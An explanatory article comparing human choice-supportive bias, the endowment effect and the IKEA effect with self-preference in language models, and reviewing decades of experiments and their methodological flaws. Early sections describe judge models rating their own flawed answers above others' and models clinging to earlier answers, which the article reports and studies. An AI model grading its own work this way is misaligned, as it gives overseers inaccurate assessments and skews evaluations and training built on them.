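# Do AI models overvalue their own choices and work as people do? Choice-supportive bias, the endowment effect and machine self-preference

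## What is being compared, and what would count as a real counterpart?

People tend to think better of a thing once they have chosen it, made it or come to own it. Psychologists and economists have studied these tendencies for decades. More recently, researchers have reported similar tendencies in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In some tests, these models favour answers and texts they produced themselves.

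Suppose a woman hesitates for weeks between two cars that suit her about equally well, then buys one. A month later she often praises its quiet engine and can hardly remember what she liked about the other. For the machine case, suppose a language model has to say which of two solutions to a maths problem is better. It picks the one it wrote, which contains an error, over a correct one from a different model.

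The buyer remembers choosing the car, paid a lot of money for it, and has to live with it. The model has done none of this in any obvious sense. So the two cases could arise in the same way, or they could be similar outcomes with unrelated causes.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to rate or remember an option more favourably because one chose it. A buyer who praises her car shows this bias only if choosing the car raised her opinion of it, not if she praises it because it is the better car or because she had liked it more all along. In *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review of memory research, Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) distinguish four ways in which a memory can favour a choice. The buyer may credit her car with a feature of the one she rejected (misattribution), remember its fuel consumption as lower than it was (fact distortion),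 recall an advantage that nobody mentioned (false memory), or forget its faults sooner than its merits (selective forgetting).

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, even if one didn't choose it, as with a gift. Economists usually measure it by comparing willingness to accept, the lowest price at which someone would sell the thing, with willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would buy it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an economist who had bought Bordeaux wines years earlier, including some $10 bottles that would now sell for $200 at auction. The economist would neither sell one of these bottles at the auction price nor buy another, so the willingness to accept was above $200 and the willingness to pay was below it. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this gap to loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight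 to losing something than to gaining it. An owner can therefore be reluctant to part with a wine without thinking it is any better, which means that a selling price and a quality rating measure different things, for machines as well as people.

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one made or assembled it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, named it after the Swedish company whose furniture comes in pieces. They give the example of a homeowner who lays a brick path by hand and expects it to raise the price of the house, while buyers see a badly laid path. They argue that the labour has to succeed, and that people don't become as attached to a job they leave half-finished.

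Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than independent judges or an answer key would support. The outside standard is needed because a strong model that always votes for its own answers may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly and counts only how much more likely a model is to vote for its own inferior answer than for a similarly inferior answer from another model. Suppose a model votes for its own wrong solutions 40% of the time and for other models' wrong solutions 35% of the time, when both are compared with the same correct solutions. Its self-preference is then 5 percentage points, and the remaining 35 reflect its inability to tell right from wrong on problems it could not solve.

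The effects differ in how the judge is related to the thing being judged. The judge may have chosen it, may own it, or may have made it. In self-preference, the thing may also resemble what the judge would have produced. In people's daily lives, choosing, owning and making tend to occur together, since someone who assembles a bookcase has usually chosen and paid for it too. Experimenters have to separate them, for instance by assigning people an option they did not choose, or by having them build something that belongs to the laboratory.

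A model's answer combines several factors in much the same way, because the model chose it over other possible answers, wrote it, and used a style it is prone to. Resemblance to the judge's own style has no close match among the three human effects. It can also have an effect without authorship, since a judge may give the same high mark to a stranger's text that happens to read like its own. Ownership fits models worst. Nothing belongs to a model in the ordinary sense, though a prompt can tell it to play an owner. Researchers also still dispute how strong the human effects are and what produces them.

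### What a language model does with its own earlier words

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this for each token in the answer. The text the model works from is called its context. In a chat, the context consists of turns, which are messages marked as coming from either the user or the model.

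Training sets the probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing, including arguments in which people defend what they said and reviews in which they praise what they bought. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and by using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may depend on human ratings or on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. Pretraining could make a model favour its own answers by teaching it to imitate people, and post-training could do so if firm or consistent answers happened to earn more reward.

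Once training is over, the model's internal numbers stay fixed while it answers, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat the model as a function without memory that takes in text and returns an answer. Anything it needs from an earlier exchange has to be in that text. Chat services make the model seem to remember by sending the earlier conversation along with each new message. Some systems also store notes and put them into later conversations. Without such additions, the model works in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains the work to be judged but not the exchange that produced it.

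A model's record of having chosen something is a line of text in a model turn, and an experimenter can delete that line, alter it or attribute it to somebody else. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) note in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that they can also measure a model's confidence in an answer, then ask the question again without the model remembering either the answer or the confidence. Nobody can do this with a human volunteer. They calculate confidence from the token probabilities, corrected to match how often the model is right. If the model must reply "a" or "b" and the corrected probability of "a" is 0.8, its confidence in "a" is 0.8.

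A judge model is a language model that scores or ranks answers, either its own or those of others. Its choice between two answers also depends on token probabilities. Developers use judge models in place of human raters to compare systems and to select material for post-training. A judge that favoured its own output would therefore skew the comparison, and models trained on its judgments could pick up its tendencies.

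The last concept is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a particular model. To compute it, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token in turn, forms the geometric mean of these probabilities, and divides one by the result. Two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4, hence a perplexity of 4. An example in two lines:

*She poured the coffee into a cup.*
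*She poured the coffee into a violin.*

The lines differ in one word, but a model that has learned from ordinary English will give "violin" a tiny probability at that point, so the second line has higher perplexity. Low perplexity means a text is close to what the model would write. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model because they consist of tokens it gave high probability. But somebody else's plain prose may also have low perplexity, so a judge that simply favours unsurprising text could appear to favour itself.

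### Three grades of likeness

A model can have a counterpart to a human bias in three senses, from weakest to strongest. The behaviour may be similar, it may also arise under similar conditions, or it may also have a similar cause.

Likeness in behaviour means that a model shows the same outward pattern as people. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of biases in language models, uses "cognitive bias" in this sense, for behaviour that functionally resembles a human bias, and makes no claim about the underlying process. The evidence must still include a comparison showing that the model rates the same answer higher when it has chosen or written it than when it has not, or higher than the answer's quality warrants.

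Likeness in conditions is a stricter grade, met when the circumstances that strengthen, weaken or remove the bias in people do the same in the model. Human biases often shift with circumstances such as cognitive load, which is roughly how much a person has to keep in mind at once. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) addresses this point and warns that biased output alone does not confirm that a model simulates human thinking. To test for this grade, an experimenter changes one circumstance at a time and checks whether the bias shifts in the same direction in people and in models. This grade also bears most directly on remedies. If a bias fades in both people and models when the judge no longer knows who produced the work, there is some reason to try on models what has helped people. A shared outward pattern alone gives much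 less reason to do so.

Likeness in cause means that the same process produces the bias in people and in AI models. "Process" here means the procedure a system uses to solve a problem, as distinct from the problem itself and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) takes this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. If the physical parts also had to match, no machine could qualify, because brains and computer chips differ in almost every physical detail.

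Behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify the procedure, and van Duijn and colleagues describe two further kinds of evidence. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity, such as whether an answer in the context is the model's own. A successful probe would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A stronger test is to alter the internal activity and see whether the output changes. This requires access to the model's inner workings, so outside researchers can mostly do it only with small models whose developers have made those workings public. Establishing a common cause also requires knowing the cause in people, which a probe can't reveal.

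Sticking with an answer shows how much the grades can differ. Suppose a man says, wrongly, that Turin is further north than Milan. When a colleague objects, he holds to his answer more firmly than he would have if he had heard the objection before committing himself. A model matches him in behaviour if it gives the same wrong answer and repeats it when the next user turn contains the same objection, but accepts the objection when the experimenter blanks out its earlier reply.

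An experimenter could also tell the model, falsely, that its earlier answer came from a different model. A person would presumably defend a stranger's answer less strongly than their own. If the model also gives up the answer more readily when it is attributed to another model, then the similarity includes one of the conditions that affect the behavior, as well as the behavior itself.

The causes may still have nothing in common. The man may be embarrassed to back down in front of a colleague. Or he may have forgotten how he reached his answer, and take having given it as a sign that he had good reasons. Kumaran and colleagues discuss two comparable explanations for models, a drive for self-consistency and the use of the visible answer as a proxy for the evidence behind it. They suggest that people and machines may share a basic strategy of staying consistent, which would be a common cause.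 But the models' behaviour could also come from a pattern in human writing. People in texts often repeat their own claims and are quicker to drop other people's, so the most likely continuation of a dispute is one in which each speaker holds his ground. A model that had learned only this pattern would keep its own answer and let go of a stranger's without feeling embarrassed or weighing the evidence.

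Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that models can pick up economic biases from descriptions of human behaviour, even when the description plainly calls the behaviour a bias. Such copying makes it harder to compare models with people. The better a model imitates people, the more it will show a bias under the same conditions as they do, and the less we can learn from those conditions about how the model produces its answers.

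The opposite mistake is to rule out a counterpart too readily. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, object to "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's ability as not genuine because it works differently from a human's. They also warn that a model may fail a test for incidental reasons, such as an awkward answer format, and that researchers readily make this allowance for people but seldom for machines. They are writing about competence rather than bias, but both warnings apply here. Finding no bias with one badly worded prompt does not show that the model has none. A judge model that overrates its own wrong answers is still grading incorrectly, even if the cause is only imitation or a preference for low-perplexity text.

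## Do people really think better of what they have chosen?

The standard test dates from the 1950s. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had women students at the University of Minnesota rate eight manufactured articles, among them a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. He told them that the manufacturers wanted their opinions and would pay each of them with one of the articles. There weren't enough of the popular ones to go round, he said, so each student would have to choose between two that a schedule had picked at random. In fact he picked the two from her own ratings. One was an article she had rated at about 5, 6 or 7. In a close choice she had rated the other half a point to one and a half points lower, and in an easier choice two or three points lower. Once she had chosen, Brehm put the article in its box, tied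 the box with string and placed it with her belongings. She read short reports on four of the products and then rated all eight again. (No student got to keep her article, and Brehm notes that only two or three of the 225 resented it.)

Ratings of the chosen articles rose and ratings of the rejected ones fell, a pattern psychologists call spreading. The spread is the chosen article's rise plus the rejected one's fall. Among students who had read no report on either article, it was 0.92 points after a close choice (0.26 up, 0.66 down) and 0.62 after an easier one. That difference could have been chance, but the difference was larger among students who had read reports on both articles, whose spread was 0.79 after a close choice and 0.11 after an easier one. Brehm also gave 30 students an article without letting them choose, and their ratings of it didn't rise. All these figures allow for the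 drift he saw in the ratings of articles that played no part in a choice.

Leon Festinger, who supervised Brehm's thesis, had a theory that predicted the spread. He used the term cognitive dissonance for the unpleasant tension people feel when what they think and what they do don't fit together. A student who takes the toaster has given up the radio, so whatever she likes about the radio conflicts with her choice. She can't take the choice back, but she can relieve the tension by thinking less of the radio or more of the toaster. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a popular account of the theory, compares the tension to hunger, since both drive a person to seek relief. The ratings should spread more when the choice is close, because the rejected article then has more good points.

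Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that no such tension is necessary. According to his self-perception theory, people often don't know their own preferences and infer them from their behaviour, as they would a stranger's. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2023) gives the example of a shopper who can't say whether she likes a certain shampoo but remembers buying it. She supposes that she had a good reason, concludes that she likes it, and buys it again. She may have forgotten that she was in a hurry or that the shampoo was on offer.

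Both theories predict a spread in Brehm's experiment, but dissonance requires something like discomfort in the chooser, while self-perception requires only a record of the choice and a guess about the reasons behind it. It is easier to imagine a language model having that record and making that guess than having something like discomfort.

### A choice also reveals a preference

For half a century, psychologists assumed that the average spread would be zero if choosing changed nobody's mind. Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that it can be well above zero even then. A rating is a rough measurement of a preference. The choice is a second measurement of the same preference, so it gives some evidence of whether the first rating was too high or too low.

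Suppose a woman rates two posters and gives both a 5. Her true opinion, meaning the average rating she would give if she could rate each poster afresh many times, is 6 for the first and 4 for the second. When the experimenter offers her one of them, she takes the first because she prefers it. Her next ratings will also contain errors, but on average they will be 6 and 4.

| | First rating | True value | Second rating, on average | Change |
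|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster she takes | 5 | 6 | 6 | +1 |
| Poster she leaves | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

The spread has grown by 2 points, although her preference has not changed. An experimenter who sees only the ratings would conclude that taking the first poster made her like it more.

People rate things too low about as often as too high, so these errors cancel out over all the posters together. But they don't cancel once the experimenter sorts the posters into chosen and rejected, because when two posters have the same rating, people tend to choose the one they had underrated. The more closely choices follow preferences, the larger the bias. If people in this woman's position took the better poster only 80% of the time, the average spread would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. If they tossed a coin, it would be zero.

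The objection also explains the finding that had seemed to support Festinger most directly, that the spread is larger after close choices. When someone has rated one article far above another, the experimenter can predict her choice and learns little from it. The experimenter learns more from a close choice, so the bias is larger. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, tested this by simulating participants who rated, chose and rated again with preferences that never changed. Over 10,000 runs, choices between equally rated items produced a clear spread and easy choices produced no noticeable one, which is the pattern dissonance theory predicts.

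Chen and Risen went further and offered a proof that the spread must be positive whenever ratings are unbiased but imprecise and choices partly follow preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi disproved this general theorem in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, with a model that meets all the conditions but can still give a negative spread. The result does hold when both items have the same first rating, as the posters do. Selinger and Tapp (2018) explain how it can fail otherwise in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*. If a person must choose between the items she ranked first and last out of fifteen, she will almost certainly take the first. The first item can't rise and the last can't fall, so errors in the rankings can only bring the two closer together.

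Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the old design is flawed, but argue that the flaw can't easily explain decades of positive results, since it doesn't always bias them in the same direction. This argument is weaker than it seems, because most experimenters offered people items with equal or nearly equal ratings, and for such items the bias usually favours a positive spread.

Experiments on models can have the same flaw. A model that picks one of two answers and later scores it higher might have scored it higher before choosing, too.

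### What survives the objection

To fix this problem, Chen and Risen had the control group choose too, but last. They asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Between the two rankings, half of the students chose between the prints they had initially ranked 7th and 9th. The other half, the control group, made that choice after the second ranking. A choice that hasn't happened yet can't change a ranking, so any spread between the chosen and rejected prints in the control group must come from what the choice reveals about preferences the students already had. The spread was 1.75 places in the control group and 2.20 in the group that chose earlier, a difference well within chance.

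The same data show how the older method could mislead. Brehm dropped 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower, but kept everyone in his gift group, which made no choice. He checked that the omission couldn't account for his main results. But it removed the people whose first ratings were most likely to be wrong from only one group. When Chen and Risen made the same omission in their own data, they got a statistically significant "effect" of choosing that the proper comparison did not support.

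The students in that experiment each made a dozen choices and knew they would take home only one of the prints they picked, so they may have had little to feel uneasy about. So in a second experiment, Chen and Risen promised 100 people the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it (p = 0.06; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time). Taken at face value, about half of the 1.94-place spread was a real effect of choosing.

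Other designs need no control group. In the simplest one Selinger and Tapp propose, everyone chooses between the same two objects, say a hairdryer and a toaster, regardless of how they ranked them. If nobody changes their mind, the first and second rankings are two draws from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average spread. But swapping them also turns every rise into a fall, which reverses the sign of the average. The average spread must therefore be zero if nobody changes their mind, and a reliably positive spread would be evidence that people had.

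Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people make choices that could not reflect their existing preferences. Their 21 volunteers rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there. The experimenters then told them that the names of two destinations would flash up too briefly to be seen consciously, and asked them to choose the left or the right one. In fact, only meaningless symbols flashed up. After the choice, the screen showed two names, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one the volunteer had supposedly picked. When the volunteers rated the destinations again, their ratings of the starred ones rose and their ratings of the others did not change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice, and ratings did not change in either group.

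The volunteers' choices did not reflect their tastes, so the objection doesn't apply. Their belief that the choice was theirs seems to be what mattered. The evidence is not strong, though, because the choices were hypothetical and the difference between chosen and rejected destinations fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Johansson et al. (2013) report a similar shift after misleading people about which of two faces they had chosen.

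Pooled results are stronger evidence than any one of these small experiments. Meta-analyses express the effect as *d*, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Izuma and Murayama cite a value of 0.61 for the older literature. When they pooled four results from experiments that addressed the objection, they got 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 such studies, covering 2,191 people, and got 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that journals' preference for positive results had produced the effect.

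The larger and later figure is the better estimate, and it is still about a third lower than the old one. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.40 means that a person who has chosen will show more spread than a person in the control condition about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The effect doesn't always appear, though. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested 586 people with gambles for real money. Each person first chose between a target gamble and one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so the experimenters could decide at random who would take the target and who would turn it down. People then chose between the target and a new gamble, with neither plainly better. Those who had taken the target earlier chose it in 6.05 out of 8 of these later choices on average, and those who had turned it down chose it in 6.02. The experiment was large enough to have a good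 chance of detecting an effect half the size of Enisman and colleagues' estimate.

This result does not refute dissonance theory, since a person who takes the plainly better of two gambles has nothing to regret. It does suggest that the act of choosing alone adds little to how highly people value an option when the options are clear and the sums are known. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports no change in an experiment that specifically asked people to compare the items.

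Other researchers have looked for the effect in choosers with little language or memory. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, who let four-year-olds choose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. The children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, but they should take it about a third of the time even if their preferences never change. Suppose a child prefers sticker A to sticker B. Once sticker C is included, her order of preference must be ABC, ACB or CAB, and she prefers B to C in only one of the three. The result looks like a turn against the rejected sticker only if one expects 50%, which Selinger and Tapp note is essentially the mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which most players ignore the information in the host's choice of which door to open.

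Egan and colleagues later had children choose blindly, but Izuma and Murayama point out that the researchers then measured the children's preferences through another blind choice, which can't reveal a preference. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports the effect in seven experiments with 189 infants too young to speak. Infants can also have preferences before they choose, so experiments like these count as evidence only to the extent that they rule out those earlier preferences.

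Lieberman and colleagues found in 2001 that people with amnesia moved chosen prints up their rankings and rejected ones down, as other people did, which seemed to show that the effect needs no conscious memory of the choice. Chen and Risen reply that their choose-last group also showed a spread, although its members had not yet made the choice and so could not remember it. The amnesia results are therefore no longer good evidence that remembering is unnecessary. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (2014) links the effect to memory of particular past events, which fits the view that remembering matters.

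### How people remember what they chose

People can also favour what they chose by misremembering the options. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates. Each option was described by a list of good and bad features, such as "quite intelligent" and "easily discouraged". After 5 or 45 minutes of unrelated tasks, the students saw these features mixed with new ones and had to say whether each had belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

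The researchers scored how far these answers favoured the chosen option. The score rose when students attributed good features to that option or bad features to its rival, and fell when they did the reverse. Each student was compared with the average for the whole group, so that the score would be zero if people's choices did not affect their memories. The score was 0.22 standard deviations for the job candidates and for the dates, and 0.35 and 0.44 in two groups who chose a roommate. Students who had to cross out one roommate, rather than circle one, favoured the remaining roommate by 0.28.

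Some of this came from correct memories, since in several of the tests students recognised more of the good features of the option they had chosen. But they also attributed good features of the rejected option to the chosen one, and in some tests they credited the chosen one with good features that neither description had contained, which closer attention to the favourite while deciding can't explain. The bias was weaker for bad features, which students remembered more accurately.

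This still leaves a problem like the one Chen and Risen found in the ratings. A student who chose Marisa over Luke for the job presumably liked Marisa better already, and might credit her with good qualities for that reason alone. To separate the effect of choosing from the effect of an existing preference, an experimenter has to change what people believe they chose.

In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) first used forgetting to separate what people chose from what they believed they had chosen. Two days after making five choices, 50 of their 80 students were wrong about at least one. In those cases, their memories favoured the option they thought they had chosen over the one they really had. But the memories could also have caused the mistaken belief. Someone who mostly recalls the black car's faults may conclude that she must have chosen the red one.

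In their second experiment, Henkel and Mather therefore brought students back after a week and gave them sheets with their supposed choices circled, but circled the wrong option for two of the pairs. Among the 48 students who accepted the reminders and could give reasons for the choices they had never made, the bias score was 0.50 after false reminders and 0.47 after true ones, so what they had really chosen made no measurable difference to the strength of the bias. A student who wrongly believed she had chosen an apartment would tend to credit it with being "sunny and bright". Students also rated memories that favoured the supposed choice as more vivid, even for features they had never seen.

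People can show the bias even when they don't believe they made the choice themselves. In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel assigned options to some participants and told them that the selection was in their best interest, based on their personality profile. These people's memories also favoured the assigned option, while people who believed the selection was random showed no such bias. This looks more like an inference than a defence of one's own decision. The inference is often reasonable, because an option that somebody selected for good reasons probably had more good features. Mather and colleagues suspect that strong feelings make the bias worse, but the students in their own study showed it even when the choice was between hypothetical roommates.

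## Why do people ask more for what they own or have made?

People also overvalue things they never chose. In most experiments, people who are given a mug ask more for it than others would pay, even though they have no decision to justify.

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports the simplest test. Knetsch gave each student in one class a coffee mug and had them fill in a short questionnaire. He then showed them a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate and offered to trade it for the mug. Students who wanted to trade held up a piece of coloured paper, and an experimenter made the swap on the spot. A second class started with the chocolate and could trade it for a mug. A third class started with nothing and chose one or the other.

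| Started with | Students | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Nothing | 55 | 56% | 44% |

Only about one student in ten gave up the item they started with, whichever it was. If ownership had made no difference, about the same share of each class would have ended up with a mug.

These percentages don't show how much more the students valued their own things. A tiny preference for keeping what one has can decide the matter for people who like both items about equally, as Ericson and Fuster (2013) point out in their review *The Endowment Effect*. Prices are more informative, and surveys had already found large gaps between buying and selling prices. In one that Knetsch cites, hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a duck habitat, but would demand $1,044 to accept it. These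 answers were hypothetical, however, so Knetsch ran a second test with real goods and money. He gave 41 students two chocolate bars each and asked for the smallest sum they would take for them. Another 39 got two dollars each and named the smallest number of bars they would take for the money. The bar owners' answers implied an average value of $1.83 per bar, compared with $0.90 for the other group.

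### The mug markets

Some economists expected the gap to disappear in a proper market. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested this in a market with 44 students at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens that the experimenters would buy back for a stated sum, which differed from student to student. Each student marked on a list the prices at which they would trade, and the experimenters calculated the price at which supply met demand. The students traded 12, 11 and 10 tokens over three rounds, compared with a predicted 11 in each. They evidently understood the rules and were not generally reluctant to trade.

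In an experiment described in a 1991 review by Kahneman and colleagues, every second student got a university mug that cost $6 at the bookstore. Since the mugs were handed out by seat, about half of the students who liked them most should have started without one, so about half of the 22 mugs should have been traded. Over four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay more than $2.25 to $2.75. Pens traded only slightly more often, with 4 or 5 trades per round out of a predicted 11. The gap did not narrow over the rounds, though in some other markets it does as traders gain experience.

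Letting people bargain in pairs made little difference. In each of 35 pairs, one student won a chocolate bar in a simple game, and the other got a ticket worth $3 to its holder and $5 to the winner. The pairs could haggle for as long as they liked, and 29 of them agreed on a price for the ticket. When they then bargained over the chocolate, only 7 winners sold their bars, compared with a predicted 17.5.

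A low volume of trade could mean that owners don't like to sell or that buyers don't like to spend. To find out which, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler added a group of choosers, who had no mug and decided, at each price, whether to receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers face the same two outcomes, a mug or the money. The median prices in two such experiments were as follows.

| | Students | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
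|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University | 77 | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| University of British Columbia | 117 | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Choosers valued the mug at no more than half of what sellers asked, so most of the gap comes from the owners. Sellers' higher prices can't be explained by the gift having made them richer, since choosers were just as well off.

### Fear of loss or fondness for one's own things?

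The usual explanation is loss aversion. Ericson and Fuster express it as a formula. Suppose a woman owns a mug and can swap it for a pen. Let *m* and *p* be the enjoyment she would get from the mug and the pen, leaving aside any feelings about gaining or losing them. Let η be the weight of those feelings relative to ordinary enjoyment, and λ the factor by which a loss counts for more than an equal gain. If she keeps the mug, she gets *m*. If she swaps, she gets *p*, plus η*p* for the gain of the pen, minus ηλ*m* for the loss of the mug. She should therefore swap only if

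*p* ≥ *m* × (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η).

With η = 1 and λ = 2, the fraction is 3/2, so the pen has to be worth 1.5 times as much to her as the mug. If losses counted no more than gains, λ would be 1 and she would take whichever she liked better.

The result depends on what she treats as her starting point. If she expects to go home with the pen, keeping the mug means losing the pen. This inverts the fraction, so she will swap even for a pen worth two-thirds as much to her as the mug. Ericson and Fuster argue that expectations and past ownership, like present ownership, can shift the starting point, and that a good theory may need several starting points at once.

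The formula doesn't assume that owning the mug makes the woman like it more, since *m* is the same whether she owns it or not. An experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe fits this. Half of a class of 63 students got a pen, and the other half got a token for an unspecified gift. All of them ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness and then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. 56% of the students who already had a pen chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others, but the pen owners had not ranked it as more attractive than the others had.

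The rival explanation is that people become attached to what is theirs, whether or not they stand to lose it. Comparing sellers with buyers can't separate the two explanations, because sellers both own the mug and face losing it. In *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?*, Shu separated them by giving some students a mug and asking what they would pay for a second, identical one. These students owned a mug but weren't being asked to give it up. They should offer about as much as ordinary buyers if loss aversion causes the gap, and about as much as sellers ask if ownership does.

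Buyers who already owned a mug offered $4.52 on average for a second one. Sellers asked $4.26, and buyers without a mug offered $2.47. To check whether people would pay more than twice as much for a pair as for one mug, Shu asked a fourth group to price two mugs together, and they offered $2.22 per mug. Both groups of owners also liked the mug better than buyers without one did, with average ratings of 4.7 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale. *Bad riddance or good rubbish?* (2009), which Shu and Morewedge later published with colleagues, also concludes that ownership rather than loss aversion causes the effect.

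This is good evidence that ownership can raise a price without any prospect of loss, but weaker evidence that loss aversion adds nothing. The four groups together had only 90 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between sellers and owners. In a second experiment, 78 students set prices on behalf of a future participant who would be either buying or selling. Students who had a mug themselves set an average price of $4.61, and those who had none set $3.56. Whether they were pricing for a buyer or a seller made no measurable difference. This time, however, owners' predictions of how much the other person would like the mug were no higher than non-owners' predictions.

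So owners reliably ask more for an object without reliably rating it higher, and the ratings are more relevant to a comparison with judge models. Shu does cite one experiment, by James Beggan in 1992, in which people who owned a drinks insulator rated it higher than people who didn't. The participants believed they were taking part in a survey of consumer preferences.

If people inflate the merits of whatever is theirs, they should also think better of an unpleasant thing once they own it. *Ownership Polarization*, a 2020 dissertation, tested this with mixed results. Owning unpleasant goods made people think worse of them in three studies and better of them in three others, and had no significant effect in two studies and a replication attempt. The author suspects that the outcome depends on a condition nobody has yet identified.

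### The order of reasons and the fear of a bad deal

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed query theory, which can explain the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices without a feeling of loss or an attachment to the object. In this theory, people set a price by thinking of reasons to trade and reasons not to, and the reasons they think of first make later ones harder to recall. A seller thinks first about the mug she would be giving up, so its good points come to mind more easily than uses for the money. A buyer thinks first about the money, so the reverse happens. Shu reports that, by changing the order in which people considered their reasons, the researchers could produce a gap among people who owned nothing and remove it among owners.

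This account has unusually direct support compared with its rivals, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it. Shu reads the result as partly favouring loss aversion, since it shows that a positive or negative frame of mind can change a price. But ownership could also work through the order in which people think of reasons, in which case the two accounts would not compete. This account also doesn't explain why owners think of the mug first.

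Another explanation is that people are mainly avoiding bad deals, which Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick showed in 2012, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Suppose a mug sells for $6 in shops but is worth only $3 to a particular student. As a buyer, she offers $3. As a seller, she would gain by accepting $4, but that seems a poor price for a $6 mug, so she holds out for more. In seven experiments, Weaver and Frederick found that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices tended to shrink or vanish when they brought the market price closer to what the item was worth to people. Their account explains asking prices well, but it is harder to apply to Knetsch's first test, in which students could swap one object for another and nobody named a price.

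### Do people misunderstand the procedure?

Many of these experiments use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. A seller states the lowest price she would accept for her mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the mug. Her best policy is to state her true minimum. If the mug is worth $4 to her but she writes $6 in the hope of getting more, and the experimenter draws $5, she keeps the mug when she could have had $5.

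Outside the laboratory, however, sellers often gain by asking for more than they would accept, and they may do so out of habit even when it doesn't help them. Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave students a card that the experimenter would redeem for $2 and let them sell it by this procedure. The best price to name was $2, but 83% named a price that was off by more than five cents, and these prices tended to be too high. A seller who makes this mistake will appear to overvalue what she owns, even though she knows exactly what it is worth.

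Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when they trained people in the procedure and let them practise for real money. Plott and Zeiler (2010) explain in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that participants practised on fourteen lotteries before pricing a mug. Four paid a fixed sum, so their value was plain, two were small gambles and eight were larger ones.

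Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs, but they found a lasting gap for lotteries. They noted that Plott and Zeiler's own data, which the original paper had not reported in detail, also contained a lottery gap. If training removed the mug gap by removing confusion, we would expect it to remove the lottery gap too, since the people and the procedure were the same. Plott and Zeiler reply that the lottery rounds were themselves the training, so nobody had practised before them. They also say that many of the answers made no sense, and that buyers and sellers seemed to hold different beliefs about the same lottery. They add that they claimed only to have removed the gap in the mug experiments that economists cite as proof of loss aversion.

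The result for mugs is itself in doubt. *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) reports a failed attempt to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings.

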